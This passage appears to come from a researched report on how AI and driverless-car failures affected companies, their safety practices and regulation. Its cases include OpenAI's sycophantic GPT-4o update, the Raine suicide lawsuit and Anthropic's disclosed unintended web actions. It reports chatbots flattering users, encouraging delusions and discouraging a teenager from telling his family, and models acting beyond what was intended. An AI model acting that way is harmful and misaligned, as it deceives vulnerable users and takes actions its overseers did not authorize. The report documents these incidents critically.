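| Revenue in its best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In 2024, Character.ai's monthly computing bill was 2.6 times its highest-ever monthly revenue, and the first lawsuit came only in October of that year. By 2026 the company had halved that bill, partly by adapting freely available models instead of building its own, but computing and salaries still cost about $9.5 million a month. Even at its record monthly revenue, it would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal fees. The company concedes in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

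This calculation leaves out any revenue the company lost because of the failures. To cover computing and salaries in 2026, the company needed 1.8 times its record revenue, so the failures would have had to cut its potential revenue by almost half to explain the shortfall. The ban on chats for minors probably didn't cut it that much. By the states' count, minors held 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts, or about a tenth. They may have chatted more than adults or lied about their age, but few 15-year-olds pay for subscriptions.

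Demand for such products didn't collapse either. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That averages $50 million a month, about ten times what Character.AI earned in its best month. Competitors had found a way to make a profit from AI companions, or at least to bring in more revenue.

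The founders' departure explains part of the decline better than the lawsuits do. Shazeer and De Freitas left before Garcia sued, so publicity from the lawsuits cannot have driven them out. Siegler (2026) argues in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Google "gutted" the company, but accepts that its safety problems were older than the deal. In September 2026, the next chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left for Disney and took many of the technical staff along. Other employees quit because they doubted the company would survive.

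The failures probably did the most damage by making it harder to raise money. Many AI companies lose money on every conversation, and Koebler notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have survived by repeatedly finding new investors. Character.AI had to seek investment after its founders had left and Google had licensed its technology, and while it faced lawsuits of unknown cost. In its court application, it said that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. The lawsuits may have determined when it failed, even though they did not make it unprofitable.

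Google was a defendant in the same litigation and also settled, but it earns billions of dollars a month from advertising, so the settlements were a minor expense. As Allmendinger and colleagues suggested, the same failure can help to put a start-up out of business and leave a very large company unharmed. Character.AI's bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that failures threaten large AI companies.

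### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, 17 days after it disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The timing was partly a coincidence, since the company had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026).

The filing warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also says that models may develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. Another passage considers a serious incident caused by another company's model, which suggests that Anthropic expects failures to hurt the whole industry, as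 Jarrell and Peltzman found for car recalls. The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's filing. The length is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Listing a risk makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

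Two critics found the filing too mild. Mowshowitz argues that it mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and mostly treats controlling AI as a routine matter, which makes Anthropic sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about risks to everyone else. But the SEC's disclosure rules protect investors, so a harm to the public belongs in a prospectus only if it might cost the company money.

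Before the filing appeared, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had already called models that act on their own "a real investment risk". The analyst compared this to other operational risks and expected it to grow as AI agents gained access to more systems. The likely consequences included lawsuits and tighter regulation, the analyst said.

There is no sign that the October disclosure made Anthropic's shares hard to sell. In June, Axios wrote that the company could be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed. In November, investors bought $81 billion of its shares, which implies a valuation above $1 trillion if they bought less than about 8% of the company. They might have paid more without the disclosure, but also if revenue had grown faster in the third quarter.

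Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a finer measure. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic's expected value in these markets fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. If the markets were already active on October 9, a researcher could compare prices just before and after the disclosure. This would come close to an event study, even though the company had no publicly traded shares.

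## Do AI labs change their safety practices after a failure?

AI labs usually repair the product that failed, and sometimes they add a test for the same fault. There is much less evidence that failures make them spend more on safety or slow down, partly because labs publish little about either. In the best-documented case, in 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and later added protections for teenagers after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it.

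### What companies do after most incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for official responses among the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. The database's editors, who had been tagging responses since 2023, had tagged 163 news reports about 48 incidents. Only five of those reports described a company publicly acknowledging the failure on its own initiative. The rest contained statements that journalists or regulators had asked for, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

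One of the five statements came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch in 2016. Another came from the company behind a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy, and a third from Google after Gemini produced inaccurate pictures of historical figures. The companies promised to learn from their failures but did not explain what they would do differently. Such statements don't prove that nothing changed. Google, for example, paused the image feature, which was a substantive response.

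Companies that were easy to identify were not visibly more accountable. One known organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the incidents with a response. With 48 incidents, that difference could be due to chance (t ≈ −1.6). Nobody knew who was behind the system in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a response. Most of these cases were deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, schools and legislators, since an unknown company can't respond.

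Legal pressure seems to have mattered more. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents that drew a response after a company's own system had harmed its users. In three of them, officials held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In the others, the company mostly issued a statement or temporarily switched off a feature. Seven cases are very few, but they fit the suspicion that carmakers improved after recalls because the law required them to.

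*When AI Fails, What's Next?* found responses in far more cases, because it counted actions by anyone, including courts and the police. For each of 9,705 entries in the three main incident databases, a language model read one news article and listed the actions reported in it. It found at least one action in 71% of the entries. The model then classified 6,893 of these entries, giving each up to five labels from eight broad categories:

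| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | A company revises its internal rules on AI |
| Technical and security controls | It adds a filter for harmful content |
| Operational processes | It investigates the cause of the incident |
| Transparency and accountability | It publishes its findings or helps affected users |
| Correction and restriction | It switches off a chatbot feature |
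| Law and enforcement | A regulator fines the company |
| Finance and markets | The company compensates its users |
| Avoidance and denial | It rejects responsibility and keeps the system running |

Legal action appeared in 34–45% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and restrictions in 20–25%. Denial appeared in 3–4%, which is probably an underestimate because a company's silence is rarely reported. Lawsuits and fines are probably over-represented because, unlike most internal repairs, they make the news.

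A reported response also doesn't prove that the company acted. For example, the entry on disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children counts both the removal of more than 50 channels, which outsiders could check, and a statement that thousands of people would be working to flag content, which they couldn't check. A second language model compared 375 of the extracted actions with the original articles and judged 87% of them accurate. Most of the errors left out the article's hedging or attribution, which can present a company's claim as fact.

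The study also used only one article per entry, usually the first that the database linked, so it doesn't capture whether a company kept or broke a promise six months later. Finding that out requires following a single company for longer.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and made it too eager to please. It told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, and it encouraged some people's delusions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

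OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made the model sycophantic. The company trains a model partly by scoring its practice answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

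The ChatGPT update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in a trial preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that something felt off. OpenAI released the update anyway and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

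The withdrawal was quick and easy to check, but the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. It remained the default, with adjusted instructions, until August.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to change how it tests models:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the checks before a release.
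- It would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad "personality", even if the figures looked good.
- It would give more weight to the judgement of expert testers.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI most clearly kept the first promise. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, describes how the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

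Just over a week before the GPT-5 figures appeared, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises, because the company had published only summaries and had not arranged an independent check. The figures address part of that criticism, although OpenAI produced them itself.

Outside researchers also found the new model safer. The nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and an MIT laboratory found that it responded better in simulated crises. Neither group was entirely independent, since Common Sense Media helped OpenAI develop its parental controls and the MIT laboratory had studied ChatGPT's users with the company.

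The promise to block launches is much harder to check. If OpenAI has held back a model because its testers disliked it, outsiders may never hear of it.

Some of these changes would probably have come without the April failure. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had begun developing tests for it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the failure made that work urgent. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one earlier if it had prioritized this.

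GPT-5 reduced the problem, but the commercial pressure behind it returned within six months. Some users found the new model cold. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures that had favoured the flattering update.

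### The Raine lawsuit and protections for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer its training should have prevented. OpenAI announced several new protections that day and over the following weeks.

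| Protection | First announced | Introduced | Sign of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | August 26, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | OpenAI wrote that it had begun work on family features earlier that year |
| A model that responds better to people in distress | August 26, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | The update was already in development when OpenAI announced it |
| Age prediction | September 16, 2025 | January 20, 2026 | None known |

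OpenAI released the parental controls within its own one-month deadline. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the controls work only if parent and teenager link their accounts, the teenager can undo the link (though the parent will be notified), and a determined person can get around the restrictions.

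Age prediction depends less on parents. OpenAI first described its plans in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and expected to introduce age checks in December, but they arrived about three weeks into January. The software estimates a user's age from signs such as how old the account is and when the person is usually active, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If it can't tell, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, and adults can confirm their age with a selfie.

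It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuit caused. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that the work had "already been underway", and it had introduced reminders to take breaks before the family sued. But OpenAI hasn't published the plans that would confirm its account, and work begun "earlier this year" may have started before or after Adam's death.

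The evidence on timing is better. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. So by the company's own account, the failures brought forward at least the announcement. A week later it publicly committed to a deadline for the parental controls.

OpenAI had other reasons to act. It consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the parental controls, and age prediction had a commercial use. According to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), the company was preparing to allow adult content. It would need a way to identify children before offering erotica to adults, even if nobody had sued.

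The Raine family's amended complaint alleges that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam died (TIME, 2025). If that is true, some of the later protections may have restored what the company had removed.

In October 2025, OpenAI also announced a change to its tests in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The standard safety tests for all future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis.

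The first results were poor for a model that OpenAI had presented as safer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the October one:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health emergencies | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The figures are the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules. Almost three-quarters of the replies behind the August score broke those rules, but the test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't measure how often ordinary replies to people in crisis were bad. It does show that a model can become much less sycophantic and still handle a related danger badly until someone tests for it. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the rules, and language models graded the replies, so an independent check would also be useful here.

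Even rare failures affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, that was 560,000 people.

The weakness in long conversations persisted in 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that tested GPT-5, praised the model's advice but found that it couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI has since worked on having ChatGPT carry safety information forward through a conversation, and calls recognising slowly emerging risk "a difficult, long-term challenge".

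Lawsuits have continued. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three new ones in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs that month. These numbers can't show whether the protections failed, because people often sue long after the harm. A better test would be to count only cases where the harm began after January 2026, when age prediction arrived, and to adjust for growth in users.

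### Repairs to a product and changes in development

Withdrawing the April update and adding parental controls were repairs to one product. A company can do both without changing how it builds its next model. A change in development also affects future models, which is why new car models gave the best evidence that carmakers had learned from recalls.

The closest equivalent at OpenAI is GPT-5, a new model that the company trained to be less sycophantic from its first release. The new standard tests are also a change in development if OpenAI keeps running them and holds back models that do badly.

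So OpenAI did more than repair ChatGPT, but the changes outsiders can see were narrow. They addressed faults that had just attracted attention, and safety didn't improve for every other kind of harm. In tests of whether a model produces threatening hate speech, for example, the standard version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o. The promise to let any serious behaviour problem stop a launch would have been a much broader change, but it is the one outsiders are least able to verify.

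Two episodes at one company are a small and unusual sample. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and faced intense press coverage and lawsuits from grieving families. A lab whose failure attracts less attention would presumably change its safety practices less.

### Measuring investment in safety

A lab that took a failure seriously might hire more safety researchers, give them more computing power or test its models for longer. Outsiders could use several metrics to track such changes, but each can be misleading.

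| Measure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Safety staff | Moving researchers between teams changes the count without changing the work |
| Computing power for safety research | A lab may promise a share and not deliver it |
| Testing time before release | Better software can run the same tests in fewer days |
| Outside audits | The lab may choose the auditor and decide what it can see |
| Independent safety ratings | A lab can raise its grade by publishing more, without becoming safer |

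Data are sparse for all five. Labs don't routinely report how many safety staff they have or how much computing power they set aside for safety work, so most figures come from promises, departures and leaks. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Ratings such as the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

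The gap between a model's release and its safety report is easier to check. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April before publishing their safety reports. OpenAI published GPT-5's report on the day it released the model. This apparent improvement followed the sycophancy failure but may not have resulted from it, because GPT-5 was the company's most important model in years and would probably have had a prompt report anyway.

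Most of the other evidence on OpenAI predates the April update and suggests that the company was investing less in safety. Nearly half of its researchers on the safety of highly capable AI reportedly left in the months after the superalignment team closed. The *Financial Times* reported on April 10, 2025, in an article cited by Georgetown Law, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Five days later, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks its safety framework required it to assess before a release.

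These cuts came before the failure, so they weren't a response to it, and they probably didn't cause it directly. Longer testing would hardly have helped, because none of the tests measured sycophancy and OpenAI overrode the testers who noticed that something was wrong. With more safety staff, however, the company might have finished its sycophancy test sooner. Its promises in May didn't include a minimum testing time or any figures for staff or computing power, so outsiders can't tell whether the cuts were reversed.

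In February 2026, Anthropic removed a more basic rule, its promise to stop developing more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. No particular failure appears to have prompted the decision. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it delayed a training run later that year, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

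## Do failures bring regulation forward?

Failures seem to bring regulation forward mainly where officials already have the power to act or legislators already have a pending bill. A regulator that can suspend a permit may do so within days, while a legislature that has to write a law usually needs a year or more. Most failures lead to no law at all. The timing matters because a law, unlike the voluntary promises of OpenAI and Anthropic, binds a company even if it no longer wants to comply.

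### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events are rare, and their harm falls on a particular place or group. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so officials have no time to prepare an explanation or play the problem down.

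Disasters differ greatly in what they change. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska, and Birkland credits the public outrage with ending a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear power already divided politicians. AI failures also differ in how visible they are. Television crews can film the scene after a driverless car runs someone over, but they have almost nothing to show when hiring software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

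Attention alone doesn't produce a law. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued in 1984 that major change happens during a policy window, a short period when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and politicians have a motive to adopt it, all at the same time. A disaster can draw attention overnight, but a solution can take years to draft, so it often has to exist beforehand. Most windows close before anything passes, because attention moves to another problem.

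Kingdon used "focusing event" for crises, symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland called this too broad in a 2018 paper. This matters for AI because if anything that draws attention counts as a focusing event, a researcher can find one shortly before every law.

Kingdon's theory is also weak at explaining why some policy areas hardly change for decades even though shocking events keep happening. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one answer, from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They found that an established group can control both how people define an issue and who decides it, and that large changes come when this "policy monopoly" breaks down. So the same amount of outrage can have very different results in two industries.

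### Two drug disasters

The classic examples come from American drug law. In autumn 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The 1906 drug law did not require the company to test the mixture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

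Supporters of a stronger law had been trying to get one through Congress since 1933. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first deaths became known. The deaths also led Congress to add a requirement, missing from earlier versions, that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it.

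The next big reform followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had introduced a bill in 1961, largely to lower prices. The bill was in trouble when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962. President Kennedy signed a version of it 87 days later.

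The best-known part of the 1962 law requires companies to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. The problem was that it was dangerous, and the 1938 Act already covered safety. A provision more relevant to the disaster ended the automatic approval of any drug that the FDA did not reject in time. The final law left out Kefauver's measures against high prices. So a disaster can help pass a bill whose main purpose is different, and its sponsor may not get what they originally wanted.

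Nobody knows how long either bill would have taken to pass without the deaths. The 1938 Act might have taken several more years, since attempts to pass it had already failed for five. But the Senate had already passed a version, so it might also have become law soon. The evidence that the sulfanilamide deaths led to the safety requirement is stronger, because that requirement was added to the bill only after the deaths.

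### Uber's fatal crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

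Uber stopped its tests nationwide, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended them in the state as well. Korosec (2018) pointed out in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* that this was notable because Ducey favoured light regulation and had welcomed driverless cars. But Ducey had allowed the testing by executive order, so he could halt Uber's tests without going to the legislature.

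Congress passed no law in response to the crash. Six months earlier, in September 2017, the House had approved a bill that would have required safety reports from driverless car companies, but also let them put far more of these cars on the road. The Senate's version never came to a vote in 2018, and the crash gave its opponents a powerful argument. If the crash affected federal legislation at all, it probably delayed a law that the industry wanted.

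The NTSB adopted its full report on November 19, 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death. The board investigates accidents but can only recommend rules. It asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety assessments from companies that test driverless cars, and NHTSA (2020) repeats that request in its formal reply. In June 2021, NHTSA issued its first binding order for such companies, which required them to report crashes. The order also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, and crashes involving those systems probably did at least as much to prompt it as Herzberg's death.

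California's first rules for cars without a human driver took effect on April 2, 2018, fifteen days after the crash that killed Herzberg. The state had approved them in February, before the crash, so they were not a response to her death. Their main effect was to let companies test cars with nobody at the wheel.

Uber closed its Arizona self-driving programme on May 23, 2018, after a fatal crash, and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). In 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso still paid $1 billion for about 14% of the self-driving unit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion.

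In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal that valued the unit at $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019 (Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020)). Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash is a poor explanation for the lower price, because the 2019 investors already knew about it. The unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021.

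### Cruise's crash and the limits of an all-or-nothing power

In August 2023, California let Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, run its paid service in San Francisco at all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke a permit but could not order anything milder. The department persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead of shutting the company down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

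On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service 22 days later, on October 24. Two days after that, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

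The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the danger from the cars and the company's misrepresentation of safety information as reasons for the suspension. Cruise's written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and when employees tried to show the video of the crash in a call, that part did not play. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). If Cruise had described the crash fully, the DMV might again have settled for a smaller fleet, so the suspension is as much evidence of how regulators respond to dishonesty as of how they respond to failures.

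General Motors withdrew its funding for the taxis on December 10, 2024, 435 days after the crash. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

The effects of the crash and of competition are hard to separate, because Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California while Waymo, its main rival, expanded there. But Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, a similar company, without a scandal in October 2022, a year before Cruise's crash. Most likely, Cruise was already an expensive and risky investment, and the suspension made it a worse one.

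### Waymo and a power that is easier to use

The California DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026. It can now limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The California State Assembly notes that these powers mirror what the DMV had asked Cruise to do voluntarily. This is good evidence that Cruise's failures shaped the rules, though the model was the DMV's August 2023 request that Cruise halve its fleet, which came before the crash in October.

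The rules also loosen some restrictions. They allow driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds on California's roads for the first time, and they no longer require companies to report every time a test driver or the system switches off autonomous mode. Opening the state to driverless freight would have been a reason to rewrite the rules even if a Cruise car had never hit anyone.

The DMV soon used its new power. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, though nobody was hurt. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11, six days after the first incident, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous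 vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

Under the old rules, the DMV could only have negotiated with Waymo or stopped its driverless service altogether. It had been reluctant to stop services, and before Waymo it had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The rules that followed Cruise's failures probably made the response to Waymo's faster, because they allow limited penalties, which are easier to justify after an incident without injuries.

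However, the six-day figure depends on the starting date. Waymo cars had similar incidents on May 18. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company paused its freeway rides, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen intrusions into closed work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. The ban came 177 days after May 18. The department acted only after the earlier fixes had failed, the reason it gave in an email quoted by Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

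So far, Waymo has lost much less than Cruise did. It still carries passengers on city streets, and it can return to California's freeways once it convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply.

The severity of the harm doesn't explain how quickly officials acted in these three cases. Uber's car killed someone, and Arizona acted in eight days. Cruise's car seriously injured someone, and California acted in 22 days. Waymo's cars hurt nobody but lost access to freeways in six days. Officials' powers and the company's record and honesty seem to have mattered more, but three cases are too few to be sure.

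### California's law on companion chatbots

No agency had comparable powers over chatbots, so California had to create new duties by law. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, but most people learned of his death only when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. On January 30, 2025, 100 days after the lawsuit, state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 to regulate "companion chatbots" that can form emotional relationships with users. Padilla cited Setzer's death, and later Adam Raine's, in arguing for the bill, and Garcia campaigned for it.

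Legislators amended the bill five times before the final vote, according to the version history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243* (2025). The July 3 version would have required companies to take reasonable steps against designs that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged. Companies would also have had to tell every user that the chatbot was artificial at the start of a conversation and again every three hours, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025).

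The September 4 version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) was narrower. It dropped the restriction on manipulative design and required a company to disclose that its chatbot was artificial only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Companies had extra duties to users they knew were minors. The bill still required companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and still allowed people harmed by a violation to sue.

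These amendments came nine days after the Raine family's lawsuit, when chatbots and suicide were in the news every day. They did not make the bill stricter, so public attention does not always strengthen laws. Attention may have helped the bill pass, while industry lobbyists, who follow bills clause by clause, may have influenced what it required.

The Raine lawsuit also came too late to explain most of the bill's progress. The Senate had already passed it by 28 votes to 5 when an Assembly committee considered it on July 8, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025). The legislature gave final approval on September 11, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13. The lawsuit could have affected those last two steps, but on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots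 away from children.

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and companies must start filing annual reports on July 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. By January 2026, Character.AI had stopped open-ended chats for minors, which went further than the law required. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has since analysed a bill that would expand the law's protections, for example by requiring companies to prevent sexually explicit exchanges with minors.

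California might have passed some kind of chatbot law without Setzer's death. Utah, New York and Maine also enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Maine's law covers businesses whose customers might mistake a chatbot for a person, which has little to do with teenage suicide. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes California's SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors, and of everything in the law, those protections most resemble a response to Setzer's case.

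### From failure to binding rule

The table counts days from when the failure became public. A binding rule here means one that applies to other companies too, so suspending one company's permit doesn't count.

| Failure | First official action | First binding rule that followed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fatal crash, March 18, 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's tests (8 days) | Federal order to report crashes | June 2021 (about 1,200 days) |
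| Cruise's crash, October 2, 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits (22 days) | California's new driverless-car rules | From April 28, 2026, in stages (939 days) |
| Setzer's death, public since October 22, 2024 | Texas opens an investigation of Character.AI (51 days) | SB 243 in California | January 1, 2026 (436 days) |
| Waymo's construction zone incident, November 5, 2026 | California bars it from freeways (6 days) | None yet | |

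Officials took six to 51 days to act when they used existing powers, while binding rules took between 14 months and more than three years. Surprisingly, California's legislature wrote SB 243 from scratch and still finished sooner than the state's DMV did with its new rules. An agency that changes its rules has to publish drafts, hold hearings and answer comments, and the DMV revised its text twice after the public hearing in June 2025.

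The causes of the quick actions are also much easier to establish. When regulators order a permit suspended, they usually name the incident or conduct that led to the order. Dozens of other events could have contributed to a rule that comes 939 days later.

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, traffic lights went out and Waymo's cars stopped in the road for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Four months later, California adopted rules that require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. A 2024 law, AB 1777, had already required a dedicated emergency line, so the blackout at most affected details of the rules that the DMV was still revising.

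### Failures without laws, and laws without failures

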